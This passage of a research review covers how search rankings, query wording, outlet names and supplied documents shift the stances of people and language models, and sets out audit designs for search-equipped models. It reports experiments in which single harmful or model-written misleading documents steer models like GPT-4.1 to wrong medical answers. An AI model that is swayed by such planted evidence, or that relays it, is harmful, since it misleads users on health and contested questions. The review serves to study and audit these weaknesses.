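An outlet's score is an average over its audience or its output, so individual articles can differ from it. The New York Times publishes columns by conservatives, and Fox News publishes wire reports that any outlet could run. An engine that returned only the conservative columns from left-leaning papers would look left-leaning in an audit that scores outlets.

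Kulshrestha and colleagues tested how well a source's political leaning predicts the leaning of its content by asking crowdworkers to judge 881 tweets without seeing who had posted them. When the crowdworkers found a tweet strongly partisan, its author leaned the same way about 75% of the time or more. When they found it weakly partisan, the author's leaning was little or no help in predicting the tweet's. The match is probably worse for newspapers, because each has many writers.

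Output bias measures the political leaning of the accounts behind the search results, so it does not show the results' stance towards the subject. Twitter's results for "Donald Trump" had an output bias of +0.29, meaning that more of the tweets came from Democratic-leaning accounts. The sample of those accounts' tweets that Kulshrestha and colleagues printed consists of criticism and ridicule, but Democrats posting neutral reports about Trump could have produced the same score.

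A site's score also depends on which readers the researcher counts. *Search engine effects on news consumption* (2022), a study of browsing records, reports that people who reached news sites through Google were more politically mixed than those who reached them in other ways. On a political scale from 0 to 10, the average variance was 3.59 for Google visitors and 2.92 for the others. An outlet that looks partisan from its links on Twitter may therefore have a more politically mixed readership among people who search.

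A score of zero means that equal proportions of Republicans and Democrats shared the site, not that the site is neutral. A statistical agency could score zero, as could a site full of claims that annoy both parties equally. Robertson and colleagues make this point about their own scale, and add that a score slightly to the left of zero doesn't establish a left-leaning bias.

The left-right scale is the wrong one for many contested questions. Nuclear power has supporters and opponents on both sides, and a left-leaning newspaper may run an editorial in favour of new reactors next to a report on their cost. Someone who knew that a model had retrieved articles from three left-leaning outlets and two right-leaning ones would still know almost nothing about whether those articles favoured building more reactors.

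### Scoring the pages themselves

The alternative is to score the text. *Auditing the Partisanship of Google Search Snippets* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2019) used a list of partisan words to score the short extracts on Google's results pages and the web pages they came from. Language models have since made it easy to judge the stance of whole pages.

Chowdhury, Hristidis and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing the Subjective Opinions and Justifications of LLMs and Web Search Engines*, sent 544 questions to Google and Bing, such as whether free university education benefits a state's economy. They collected up to 100 results per question from each engine, nearly 100,000 documents in all. A small open-weight model, Llama 3.1 8B, labelled each document as supporting, opposing or neutral. Each question's stance score was the number of supporting documents minus the number of opposing ones, divided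 by the total, so it ran from -1 to +1.

They then asked GPT-4.1 nano and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite for their own stance on the same questions, with no retrieved pages in the prompt. Each model answered ten versions of every question, five positive and five negated ("Is free university education not beneficial…?"). Support for a negated version counted as opposition to the original.

Google's and Bing's scores had a correlation of 0.85 on the first set of 250 questions and 0.81 on the second set of 294. The two models' scores had a correlation of about 0.75 on both sets. The correlation between an engine's scores and a model's was only 0.34 to 0.47. The web's leaning on a question was therefore a poor guide to what either model would say about it.

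Chowdhury and colleagues attribute the difference to training that makes models more balanced or cautious than the web. That may be part of the explanation, but their scoring could also make a model look balanced when it was only agreeing with each statement. A model that answered "support" to all ten versions would score +1 five times and -1 five times, for an average of zero. GPT-4.1 nano did something similar on more than a third of the first set of questions, where it still mostly supported the statement after negation had reversed its meaning.

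Google and Bing may agree less than they appear to. Chowdhury and colleagues gave all 100 results equal weight, which makes their score closer to an input bias than to an output bias. The two engines could agree closely over 100 pages and still put different pages in the top five, and a model may open only a handful. The same small model labelled both engines' results, so any consistent errors in its labels would also make the engines look more alike.

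If the low correlations between engines and models hold up, search could change a model's answers considerably. A model whose closed-book stance already matched the web's average would probably change little after reading a typical set of pages. However, the study used small models from 2025, and Chowdhury and colleagues didn't test whether reading the pages changed the models' answers.

### The disputed baseline

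To call search results slanted, a researcher has to say what the results should have looked like. Damião and colleagues, who discuss this problem more openly than most, compared Google's results for the European election with several baselines. They counted how often the headlines and web addresses named politicians or parties from each of five political groups.

Radical-right parties received more mentions than an equal split would give them. Their share of mentions on Google was also 30 percentage points above their share in the polls, 32 points above their share of seats in the previous parliament and 17 points above their share of mentions in popular news outlets. Whether ChatGPT overrepresented them depends on the baseline, since it mentioned them more than polls and past results would predict, but no more than the media did.

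Equal shares of mentions are an easy standard to understand, but they depend on how the researcher groups the parties. Damião and colleagues used five groups, with conservatives, liberals and Christian democrats combined as the mainstream right, so each group should get 20% of the mentions. Counting those three families separately would make seven groups, and each should then get about 14%. Equal shares also treat a party with 2% of the vote the same as one with 40%.

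Vote shares and polls avoid that problem, but they favour whoever is already popular. They are also a poor guide to what is newsworthy. A small party that doubles its support, or whose leader is on trial, will attract more articles than its votes would suggest, and a search engine that returned those articles would be working correctly.

Using media coverage as the baseline takes newsworthiness into account, but a search engine that copied a slanted press would then pass as neutral. In four of the five countries, the press mentioned radical-right parties more than their electoral strength would suggest. Using the amount of published material as the baseline raises a similar problem and also favors whichever side writes the most. Kulshrestha and colleagues estimated that random Twitter users had an average score of +0.25 and random tweets +0.30, both on the Democratic side, so an engine that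 sampled Twitter fairly would have produced Democratic-leaning results.

Some early researchers avoided the question by comparing each engine with the average of several. This can identify an outlier but can't detect a lean that all the engines share. In the European audit, all four engines favoured the radical right, and a comparison among them would have missed most of that lean.

An audit's verdict can depend on the baseline the auditor chooses. Suppose that 40% of the pages a model receives about nuclear power favour building more reactors and 60% oppose it. Compared with an equal split, the pages lean against nuclear power by 10 points. Compared with public opinion, they lean against it by 20 points if 60% of the public supports new reactors. Compared with everything published on the subject, they lean towards it by 10 points if only 30% of that material is favourable. If the auditor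 publishes the 40% figure as well as the verdict, readers can redo the calculation with a different baseline.

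## Experiments on how search changes people's opinions

An audit can show that a page of search results leans to one side, but not whether the lean changes anyone's mind. To find that out, researchers run experiments in which they control what people search for or see, and randomly assign people to different versions. They have done this for over a decade, and anyone testing a search-equipped model can reuse most of their designs.

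### Changing the order of results

Robert Epstein and Ronald Robertson ran the best-known series, five experiments with 4,556 undecided voters. They published it as *The search engine manipulation effect (SEME) and its possible impact* (2015), which Epstein (2023) reprinted in testimony to the US Senate.

In the first experiment, 102 people in San Diego read short biographies of Julia Gillard and Tony Abbott, rivals in Australia's 2010 election, and said which they would vote for. Hardly any of them knew either candidate, which is why the researchers chose a foreign election. They then spent up to 15 minutes using a mock search engine that gave everyone the same 30 real results, six to a page, and voted again. One group got the pages favouring Gillard first, another got the pages favouring Abbott first, and a control group got an order that favoured neither.

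| Group | Votes for the favoured candidate before searching | After searching |
|---|---|---|
| Gillard first | 8 of 34 | 22 of 34 |
| Abbott first | 23 of 34 | 24 of 34 |
| Both groups | 31 of 68 | 46 of 68 |

Epstein and Robertson call their measure "vote manipulation power", or VMP. If *x* people chose the favoured candidate before searching and *x′* did so afterwards, then

VMP = (*x′* − *x*) / *x* = (46 − 31) / 31 = 48.4%

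The net gain was 15 people out of 68, or 22%, though the reported result sounds as if nearly half the voters changed sides. Gillard accounted for 14 of the 15.

In two more San Diego experiments, the researchers disguised the bias by moving one opposing result up to fourth or third place. The VMP was 63.3% in the first and 36.7% in the second, where nobody showed awareness of the bias. In the fourth experiment, with 2,100 Americans recruited online, it was 37.1%. The fifth took place during India's 2014 general election, with 2,150 voters who knew the candidates well, and the VMP was only 10.6%.

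### What "20% or more" means

The paper's summary says that biased rankings can shift the preferences of undecided voters "by 20% or more". Zweig, in *Watching the watchers*, traces this figure to the Indian experiment, where Epstein and Robertson raised the VMP from 10.6% to 19.8% by leaving out 56 people. These people had chosen the favoured candidate before searching and then abandoned that candidate. Leaving them out lowers *x* by 56 and doesn't change *x′*:

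everyone: (805 − 728) / 728 = 10.6%

without the 56: (805 − 672) / 672 = 19.8%

Epstein and Robertson argue that a search company could avoid showing biased rankings to people who would react against them. But the company would have to identify those people in advance, whereas the researchers identified them from their final answers. Some people change their minds for no particular reason, and removing only those who moved against the ranking's bias would produce a positive result even if the ranking had no effect.

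Zweig also objects to the VMP itself, because it adds together the gains of opposing candidates, while a real manipulator would favour only one. The favoured candidate's gain was between 2% and 4% of all the Indian participants in each group. That is a better summary of the result, and a gain of that size is still enough to matter in a close election.

Zweig goes too far in rejecting the formula that Epstein and Robertson use to estimate the largest winning margin that biased rankings could overturn. The formula multiplies the proportion of voters who are online by the proportion of those who are undecided, and then by the VMP. Suppose that undecided voters start out evenly split and the VMP is 20%. The favoured candidate then gains 10% of them. Each switch changes the margin by two votes, so the margin moves by 20% of the undecided vote, as the formula predicts. Epstein and Robertson's wording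 is wrong, though, because they describe the VMP as the proportion of undecided voters who can be swayed, which in this example is 10%, not 20%.

Epstein has also often quoted a figure of 80%. It comes from one subgroup, moderate Republicans in the American online experiment. As Zweig points out, researchers who check many subgroups will find some extreme values by chance.

Epstein's group has replicated the basic effect. Epstein, Robertson and colleagues (2017), in *Suppressing the Search Engine Manipulation Effect (SEME)*, used the 2015 British election and got a VMP of 39.0%. A banner warning people that the ranking was biased cut this to 22.1%, and adding a label to each result cut it to 13.8%. Only alternating the two candidates' results removed the effect. Epstein and Li (2024), in *Can biased search results change people's opinions about anything at all?*, tested topics other than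 elections on people without strong views. The equivalent figures were 25.0% for whether artificial intelligence is useful or dangerous, 30.9% for fracking and 17.8% for whether people are born gay. They collected the data on artificial intelligence in March 2016, when far fewer people had used it.

### Order or exposure

In all these experiments, the order of the results also influenced which pages people read. Participants in San Diego spent most of their time on the first page of results, so those who saw the pro-Gillard order read mostly pro-Gillard material. The order may have affected opinions only by changing what people read.

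*This Is Not What We Ordered* (Draws, Tintarev and colleagues, 2021) reports a preregistered experiment that separated the two explanations, using debated topics such as whether zoos should exist. Participants had only mild opinions and saw one page of ten results, with equal numbers for and against. The researchers varied how strongly the order favoured one side. Most people's opinions changed after reading, but the order had no detectable effect on how much they changed. An exploratory analysis suggested that people moved towards the majority view among the pages they had opened.

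If this is right, the "search engine manipulation effect" comes largely from reading a one-sided selection of pages. Auditors of a model would then learn more from the list of pages it opened than from the ranking it received.

The evidence on repeated searching is mixed. Wang and Liu (2024), in *Cognitively Biased Users Interacting with Algorithmically Biased Results in Whole-Session Search*, had 1,321 people carry out three searches in a row on subjects such as school uniforms. Most of the change in opinion came with the first search, and the number of biased results pages did not affect the total change. The participants already held opinions, mostly favourable ones, so their views may have had less room to change. *The “multiple exposure effect” (MEE)* instead reports larger shifts after several exposures to similarly biased content.

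Search engines sometimes show a short extract above the results that answers the query directly, called a featured snippet. *Investigating the Influence of Featured Snippets on User Attitudes* (Bink, Schwarz and colleagues, 2023) found that people tended to move towards whatever stance the snippet expressed and also adopted its reasoning. An AI answer is more like a snippet than a list of links, so its stance may influence readers more than the mix of sources cited beneath it.

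None of these experiments was a field test. The ranking experiments used mock search pages and asked for opinions soon after the search. The Indian experiment comes closest because its participants were about to vote in a real election, but Epstein and Robertson say they cannot rule out that the effect was temporary.

### Changing the query

People usually choose their own search terms, which may reflect what they already believe. Leung and Urminsky (2025), in *The narrow search effect and how broadening search promotes belief updating*, examined this in 21 studies with 9,906 participants. They first asked 768 people for their beliefs about six topics and for a Google query on each. An assistant who didn't know the hypothesis rated which way each query leaned. On every topic, people's queries tended to lean towards their existing beliefs.

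In the next set of studies, the researchers assigned the queries at random. On nuclear power, half the participants searched Google for "Nuclear energy is good" and half for "Nuclear energy is bad", and then everyone gave an opinion. In another study, people read ChatGPT's reply to one of the two phrases instead. The table gives the size of the resulting difference in opinion as Cohen's *d*:

*d* = (average of one group − average of the other) / standard deviation of individual answers

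| Topic | Correlation between belief and own query | Opposite queries on Google (*d*) | Opposite queries to ChatGPT (*d*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear energy | 0.19 | 1.39 | 0.50 |
| Health effects of caffeine | 0.13 | 1.08 | 0.1 (probably a misprint) |
| Bitcoin | 0.21 | 0.69 | not tested |
| Petrol prices | 0.23 | 0.54 | 0.53 |
| Economic effect of coronavirus | 0.24 | 0.50 | not tested |
| Crime rates | 0.13 | 0.29 | 0.53 |

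A *d* of 1.39 is very large. If opinions follow a bell curve, the average person who searched for "Nuclear energy is good" ended up more favourable than about 92% of those who searched for the opposite.

People's prior beliefs correlated only weakly (0.19) with their queries about nuclear energy, accounting for less than 4% of the variation, and only 17% of those queries leaned either way. Most people ask fairly neutral questions, so the loaded phrases assigned to participants show a possible effect of wording rather than a typical one.

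Another study, with 751 people, tested the whole process from initial belief through search to final belief, using caffeine as the topic. Half the people searched with their own query and half searched for "caffeine health benefits and risks". For each extra point of initial belief, final belief was 0.64 points higher among people who used their own query and 0.55 points higher among those who used the set query. People's own wording therefore helped slightly to preserve their beliefs.

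Two of the controls are especially useful for testing models. In one, 251 people all saw the same results, but each believed the results came from a search for caffeine's benefits, its risks or both. The three groups' opinions did not differ detectably (*P* = 0.52), which suggests that the results, rather than the wording of the query, changed people's opinions in the main experiment. With about 84 people per group, however, the researchers could have missed a small effect.

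In the other experiment, participants typed a query about a food or drink whose health effects they were unsure of. The researchers' search engine secretly replaced it with the item's name followed by "health benefits" or "health risks". On a seven-point scale, average belief in the item's healthiness was 4.30 after the benefits search and 3.62 after the risks search. Participants rated both sets of results about equally useful and relevant, even though each was one-sided.

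The search terms also affected what people did. In a study of 346 students in the Netherlands, 52% of those who had searched for caffeine's benefits chose a caffeinated drink to take home, compared with 36% of those who had searched for its risks.

The ChatGPT study used GPT-3.5, which answered without searching the web. It therefore measured how much a loaded question slants the model's answer and how much that answer changes a reader's opinion. The replies mentioned the opposing view but still persuaded readers. Leung and Urminsky also tested a GPT-4 version of Microsoft's Bing that wrote its own search queries. It changed "nuclear energy is good" to "nuclear energy pros and cons", which removed the loaded wording, but it did not do this consistently. When they repeated the caffeine experiment with it, the effect reappeared.

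### Broader results as a remedy

Leung and Urminsky tried to reduce the effect by prompting users and by changing what the search engine returned. Getting people to run a second search did not weaken the link between their initial and final beliefs, although that study had only 130 participants. Asking people beforehand to imagine what the opposite query would have returned cut the difference between the "benefits" and "risks" groups from 1.67 points to 0.87 on the seven-point scale.

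For the second approach, they built a search engine that alternated results for the user's own query with results for "caffeine health risks and benefits". Average belief in caffeine's healthiness was 4.72 with the mixed results and 4.22 with ordinary ones. They found a similar difference when they instructed a chatbot answering questions about age and mental ability to cover several perspectives instead of giving the most relevant answer. In both cases, people found the broader version just as useful and relevant.

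They conclude that changing the search engine works better than prompting the user. This is plausible, because the engine can supply pages the user never thought to look for, but they did not compare the two directly. The prompting study measured the gap between people with opposite queries, while the studies of mixed results measured a change in average opinion. Average opinion can change without people who started with different beliefs moving closer together. The comparison between people's own queries and a balanced query is better evidence, because it showed that balanced results reduced the influence of prior beliefs.

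Broader search results are not necessarily more accurate. Leung and Urminsky point out that on a subject with a lot of online misinformation, broadening the results would expose some users to more of it and others to less.

### Searching to check false news

Many guides to spotting false news recommend searching for more information. Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues (2023) tested that advice in five experiments, reported in *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity*. They gave people popular news articles, usually within two or three days of publication, while professional fact-checkers judged the same articles. In the first experiment, encouraging people to search made them 5.7 percentage points more likely to rate a false or misleading article as true, a relative increase of 19%.

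The effect persisted three to six months after publication and also appeared with articles about COVID-19. In the fifth experiment, where the researchers could check that people had searched, the effect was 10.7 points. In the second, people judged an article before and after searching. Of those who had correctly rated a false article as false or misleading, 17.6% changed their answer to true, while 5.8% of those who had believed it switched the other way.

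Searching raised belief in true articles too. In the two experiments with separate control groups, the increase was larger for true articles than for false ones (7.2 points against 5.7, and 15 against 10.7). In the three experiments where the same people judged an article twice, belief rose less for true articles than for false ones. Those three are weaker evidence because they had no group that judged twice without searching. Searching may make people more likely to believe whatever they are checking.

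Aslett and colleagues suggest that searchers fall into "data voids", subjects or phrases that reliable publishers have written little about. A search engine can only rank the pages it has, so if nobody has debunked a false story, the top results may be copies of it. In the fifth experiment, a browser extension recorded Google's results. Among queries that consisted of a false article's headline or web address, 77% returned at least one unreliable news site in the top ten results, compared with 21% of other queries. The gap remained large (57% against 18%) when the researchers excluded the original article.

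One false article warned that the United States faced an "engineered famine". Of the searches about this article that used the phrase, 63% returned an unreliable source, compared with none of those that mentioned famine without the word "engineered". Reliable publishers had written about famine but had little reason to use the article's phrase.

People who got poor results were more likely to believe the false articles, while those who saw only very reliable news sites were no more likely to believe them than people who hadn't searched. This pattern fits the theory but doesn't prove it, because participants chose their own queries. Those with weaker digital skills were more likely to paste in the headline as their query, and they may also have been easier to persuade.

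Searching can also have the opposite effect. In *COVID-19 misinformation on YouTube*, 104 people gave misleading videos lower credibility ratings after searching the web. The average rating of the content fell from 2.2 to 1.9, so participants were already sceptical before they searched. The outcome probably depends on whether somebody has published a good rebuttal and whether the search terms match it.

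### Using the designs on models

An auditor can measure how much a model's own query affects its answer by copying the secret substitution that Leung and Urminsky used. The model writes a query about nuclear power, and the test software replaces it with a randomly chosen favourable, critical or balanced one. If the final answer leans the same way as the replacement, the query affects the model's stance through the pages it retrieves.

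Next, the auditor can return the same ten pages, five for and five against, in a different random order each time. This separates the effect of position from the effect of an unbalanced selection, as Draws and colleagues did with people. Recording which pages the model opens also helps, because order can affect that choice even if it doesn't affect how the model weighs what it reads.

Finally, the auditor can give the model the same pages with both wordings of the user's question. This shows how much loaded wording still directly affects the answer when the model has something to read, which a closed-book test cannot show. The false-news experiments suggest running all three tests on thinly covered subjects as well as popular ones, and checking whether the model copies distinctive phrases from the user's question into its search query.

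The effect sizes from these experiments do not carry over to models, because people and models read search results differently. Whether the order of results sways models has to be tested separately. Cohen's *d* is particularly misleading when comparing people with models because it divides a shift by the spread of individual answers. People disagree widely about nuclear power, but one model asked the same question 50 times may give nearly the same answer each time, so even a trivial shift could produce a very large *d*. The change in stance score is easier to interpret.

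## Experiments that give models a fixed set of documents

When an experimenter chooses the documents, models can differ only in how they use evidence, not in how they find it. Every model gets the same pages, or versions that differ in one detail, such as the publisher's name.

### Which passage wins

Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024), in *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, studied what makes one web page more persuasive to a model than another. They had GPT-4 write contentious yes-or-no questions, including "Can nuclear power solve climate change?", and searched Google for pages on both sides. Two models labelled each page's stance, and the researchers kept only the pages on which the labels agreed. They cut each page to its most relevant passage, a few hundred words long, and gave the model under test one "yes" and one "no" passage at a time.

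A passage's win rate is the fraction of these contests in which the model's answer agrees with it. For a passage *p* with opposing passages *o*₁ to *o*ₙ,

win rate(*p*) = [*a*(*p*, *o*₁) + *a*(*p*, *o*₂) + … + *a*(*p*, *o*ₙ)] / *n*

where *a* is 1 if the model sides with *p* and 0 if it sides with the opponent, averaged over the two orders in which the passages can appear. A pro-nuclear passage that met six opponents in both orders and won 9 of the 12 contests would have a win rate of 75%.

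Passages closer in meaning to the question won more often in every model except GPT-4, the strongest of the five. How easy a passage was to read made no difference. The researchers also edited the "yes" passages and measured the change in win rate. Adding scientific references or adopting a neutral tone did not help and sometimes hurt. Adding a first line that said the text was about the question, and then repeated the question, helped a lot.

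Search engines already favour pages that resemble the query, so a page that echoes the question could benefit twice, first in the ranking and again when the model reads it. But some of the edits that Wan and colleagues class as improving relevance also had other effects. One added a sentence that made the passage's stance obvious, which may be why it helped. The models also had to answer yes or no, whereas an assistant can describe both sides.

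Wan and colleagues did not give the models each page's web address or date. Newer experiments that do name the source find that it affects which claims models favor. In *Whose Facts Win?* (2026), every model favored a claim with a source over the same kind of claim without one. Overall, the models favored claims from governments most, then newspapers, then individuals and social media users. This is compatible with Wan and colleagues' results, because a model can ignore a list of references inside a text and still respond to a label that names the text's publisher.

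*What Counts as Evidence?* (2026) warns that a model can respond to such labels and still be wrong. *From Evidence to Belief* (Kim, Kim and Thorne, 2025) gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o science evidence from either an authoritative source or an anonymous post or private individual. The models expressed more confidence with the authoritative source, but their accuracy did not always improve. On contested questions, official sources can also be parties to the dispute. For example, an energy ministry that is building reactors is an authoritative source on its own programme but also an advocate for it.

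The models in the 2024 study answered directly, while many current ones reason first. *Same Answer, Different Future* (2026) compares the two approaches in three Qwen models, using evidence about a series of tosses. When the models answered directly, they treated a full record of 64 tosses as equivalent to 17 to 30 observations, and a summary of the same record as equivalent to 16 to 107. When they reasoned first, they treated both as equivalent to 58 to 67 observations. Reasoning may therefore make current models less sensitive to presentation than the older win rates suggest. It is less clear whether this applies to nuclear power, where the evidence cannot be counted like tosses.

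### The outlet or the article

If a model prefers articles from left-leaning outlets, it may like what they say or it may recognize the name. Dai, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Media Source Matters More Than Content*, separated these explanations using 1,340 pairs of news articles from 2024. Each pair covered the same event, with one article from a left-leaning outlet and one from a right-leaning outlet, according to the media-rating site AllSides. The researchers chose 2024 to make it less likely that the models had seen the articles in training. For each pair, the model answered a question and had to cite exactly one article. With *L* left-leaning and *R* right-leaning citations,

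citation index = 100 × (*L* − *R*) / (*L* + *R*)

Each model received the articles with their real outlet names, with no names, and with the two names swapped. If only the names mattered, the index would fall to zero without them and change sign after the swap. If only the text mattered, the index would stay the same throughout.

The last two columns of the table are estimates from the published figures. If the text contributes *t* and the name contributes *n*, the index should be *t* + *n* with real names and *t* − *n* with swapped ones. Half the sum of these two index values is then *t*, and half their difference is *n*.

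| Model | Real names | No names | Swapped names | Effect of text (*t*) | Effect of name (*n*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.15 | 5.12 | 2.70 | 5.9 | 3.2 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6.81 | 2.08 | -0.74 | 3.0 | 3.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.69 | 1.40 | -4.72 | 1.0 | 5.7 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 4.97 | 1.21 | -2.75 | 1.1 | 3.9 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 10.64 | 4.10 | -3.28 | 3.7 | 7.0 |

The estimates of *t* are close to the results without names, as expected if the two effects are additive. The outlet's name mattered more than the text in four of the five models, though only slightly more in GPT-4o mini. In GPT-4o, the text mattered more, and the model still leaned left after the swap. The paper's title is therefore too strong for GPT-4o, the most capable model tested.

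The leans are also small. Even the highest index, 10.64, means that 55.3% of citations went to left-leaning outlets. A slanted choice of citation can also leave the answer unaffected. For a question about how many jobs the American economy had added in December, the CNN and Fox articles both gave the figure as 216,000, so the answer was the same whichever one the model cited.

*In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan, Amani and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in twelve models. In one experiment, the models saw two news stories with the same meaning but different outlet labels and were asked which showed higher journalistic standards, so any consistent preference had to come from the label. In another, the models chose among left, centre and right articles on 3,855 real events. Most of the larger models favoured left-leaning and centrist outlets, and right-leaning articles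 were chosen more often when labelled with those outlets' names. Smaller models had weaker preferences.

A preference for certain outlets may not be political, since someone asked to judge journalistic standards could reasonably consider a newspaper's record. Khan and colleagues take no position on whether these preferences are desirable, but they found that a publisher's name can outweigh the content of the article, which is a problem when one outlet publishes both sides of an issue.

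The preferences were hard to remove or predict. Khan and colleagues told models not to favour any source, which had little effect and sometimes strengthened the preference for left-leaning and centrist articles. Dai and colleagues tried two similar instructions, and the left lean grew in nearly every case. Removing outlet names reduced it, but they advise against this because names also help a model avoid unreliable publishers. In Khan and colleagues' study, the source rankings that models stated often differed from the ones their choices implied, so asking a model which sources it prefers is not a good substitute for testing it.

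### The user's question

Dai and colleagues also varied the question while keeping the articles the same. They had GPT-4o write two versions of each question, one using only the left-leaning article and one using only the right-leaning article. With real outlet names, GPT-4o's citation index was 24.44 for questions written from the left-leaning article and -6.65 for those written from the right-leaning one, a gap of 31 points. Across the five models, the gap ranged from 31 to 50 points. Swapping the outlet names on neutral questions moved the index by only 6 to 14 points.

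The wording of the question therefore mattered several times as much as the outlet's name. A question written from one article will usually match that article better, so the effect of wording could be the same effect of relevance that Wan and colleagues found, rather than a tendency to agree with the user.

The effect of the outlet names also depended on the question. When the question came from the right-leaning article, GPT-4o mini and Llama cited that article more often when it carried its own outlet's name than when it carried a left-leaning outlet's name. With only neutral questions, these models would have appeared to always favour left-leaning outlets.

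Researchers can check whether a model's answer to a health question is right. *Evaluating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation to Adversarial Evidence* (Amirshahi, Bigdeli and colleagues, 2025) used 22 questions about COVID-19 treatments and 27 about other treatments. Experts had already labelled documents as helpful if they gave correct, credible information and harmful if they contradicted the medical consensus. The researchers gave models one document or none and worded each question in three ways. A consistent question assumed the correct answer, a neutral one assumed nothing, and an inconsistent one assumed the wrong answer. The table shows the percentage of correct answers to the 27 questions about other treatments.

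| Model and document | Consistent question | Neutral question | Inconsistent question |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, no document | 92.5 | 88.9 | 66.7 |
| GPT-4.1, helpful document | 97.4 | 98.2 | 93.0 |
| GPT-4.1, harmful document | 50.9 | 37.7 | 32.6 |
| GPT-5, no document | 85.2 | 81.6 | 66.7 |
| GPT-5, helpful document | 96.9 | 98.7 | 98.7 |
| GPT-5, harmful document | 47.4 | 43.4 | 36.5 |

Amirshahi and colleagues conclude that models do best on consistent questions, less well on neutral ones and worst on inconsistent ones. This order usually holds, but when given a helpful document, GPT-5 did slightly worse on consistent questions than on the others. The difference was larger on the COVID-19 questions, where it answered 86.0% of consistent questions and 95.8% of inconsistent ones correctly.

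The type of document had a much larger effect than the wording. A single harmful document cut GPT-4.1's accuracy on neutral questions from 88.9% to 37.7%. Documents a model had written to promote the wrong answer cut it to 4.4%.

Question wording also seemed to have less direct effect when models were given a document, which complicates comparisons between closed-book and search results. For GPT-4.1, the gap between consistent and inconsistent questions was 25.8 points with no document, 18.3 with a harmful one and 4.4 with a helpful one. The gap also shrank for GPT-5.

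The evidence for this is only suggestive. There were only 27 questions, and GPT-4.1's gap without documents was a difference of seven answers. With a helpful document, nearly all its answers were right, which left little room for wording to matter. The wordings also differed in more than their assumptions. One began "My doctor told me that", which gives the model evidence, and the other expressed disbelief. Real users may state their assumptions more mildly.

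When GPT-4.1 read one helpful and one misleading document, their order made little difference to its accuracy. For one set of misleading documents, accuracy on consistent questions was 39.1% with the helpful document first and 45.0% with it second, compared with 1.7% when the model saw only the misleading one. Amirshahi and colleagues also gave GPT-4.1 sets of ten passages, with either eight helpful and two misleading or the reverse. Accuracy was close to 100% when most were helpful and often very low when most were misleading. The majority always came first, so this test can't distinguish the effect of the number of passages from the effect of their position.

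### Documents against what the model learned

A document may contradict what a model learned in training. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) calls this a context-memory conflict, as distinct from a conflict between two documents. Early experiments seemed to give conflicting results on which source models follow. In 2021, Longpre and colleagues replaced the correct name in a passage with a wrong one, and models kept their original answer about 47% of the time. Xie and colleagues later used fluent passages supporting the wrong answer, and models followed them about 96% of the time.

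*Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) suggests that the quality of the passages explains the difference. If someone changes only the name in a passage about a film director, the rest still describes the original person, and a model may notice. This is plausible, but the two studies also used different models, and Jeripity Venkata did not directly compare the two kinds of passage.

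Jeripity Venkata's own experiment used 450 factual questions, mostly about films, books and other creative works. Five models first answered without a document. They then saw a single sentence asserting a wrong answer, either with or without their own earlier answer in the conversation. In a further test on 100 of the questions, the models were instructed to rely on their own knowledge. The table gives the percentage of cases in which the model adopted the wrong answer.

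| Model | Sentence alone | After answering, obscure facts | After answering, well-known facts | Told to use own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.1 | 95.3 | 71.7 | 7.6 |
| GPT-5.5 | 98.4 | 94.6 | 71.0 | 6.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97.6 | 96.0 | 94.5 | 11.8 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96.0 | 64.4 | 43.4 | 70.8 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84.7 | 84.6 | 53.8 | 50.6 |

The models followed a lone sentence almost every time. Most were less likely to follow it once they had committed to an answer, especially on well-known facts. Telling the models to use only the document had the largest effect, and all five then followed it every time.

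The high rates partly reflect cooperation, because a person who states a fact and then asks about it may well want an answer based on that statement. Without a document, GPT-5.5 was right 62% of the time and DeepSeek about 40%, so the models often had no correct belief to override. But GPT-5.5 and Claude also accepted 98.7% of the false sentences about the best-known third of the subjects, which is stronger evidence of deference.

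The instructions in these experiments make the results harder to compare with search products. Wan and colleagues told models to use only the supplied text, and Dai and colleagues told them to use only the supplied search results. Those instructions probably kept the models from using much of what they had learned in training. An assistant without such instructions has to weigh a page against what it has learned, and the page may influence it less.

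The health study also fits the idea that models hold on to familiar facts. After reading a harmful document, GPT-4.1 still answered 70.3% of the neutral COVID-19 questions correctly, compared with 37.7% of the neutral questions about other treatments. Amirshahi and colleagues suggest that developers trained models more thoroughly against misinformation about the pandemic.

Models can also answer accurately when they get a true account alongside a false one. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, GPT-4o answered 73% of science questions correctly with no evidence, 91.5% with correct evidence and 67.5% with false evidence. With false sentences added to the full correct evidence, it still scored 90.5%. There were twice as many true sentences as false ones, so the model may have followed the majority, relied on its training, or both.

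### Facts and contested values

A model answering a contested question has to weigh the arguments, because there may be no correct answer for it to recall or for a document to contradict. Its training can influence how much weight it gives each argument, even if it treats every fact in the documents as true.

*Fair or Framed?* gave seven models opinions for and against various positions, in controlled proportions, and had them write news articles. It analysed 10,850 articles on 31 topics. Even with equal numbers of opinions on each side, the articles tended to lean left, and few were neutral. When a model's preferred side was in the minority, the article gave that side more weight than its share of the opinions. Otherwise, the article followed the majority.

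On contested topics, the models' own leanings and the mix of opinions in the documents both influenced the result, whereas in the factual experiments a model usually either accepted the document's answer or kept its own. A model that favours nuclear power in a closed-book test might therefore still favour it after reading five pages on each side. But writing a news article is a different task from answering a question, and the evidence on contested topics is much more limited than the evidence on facts.

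The models also changed a supporter's statement to express the opposite view in 33% to 38% of the quotations in their articles, although the instructions forbade distortion. An auditor who only counted the people quoted from each side would miss this.

### What the model would have found

All of these experiments give models evidence that they might not have found themselves. Wan and colleagues searched for both sides of every question, and the news studies supplied an article from each side. A model that writes its own queries may find mostly one side, though this risk depends on the search engine as well as the query. Wan and colleagues noticed that Google returned many of the same pages for opposite statements, and a search for a claim that something is safe also returned pages arguing that it isn't.

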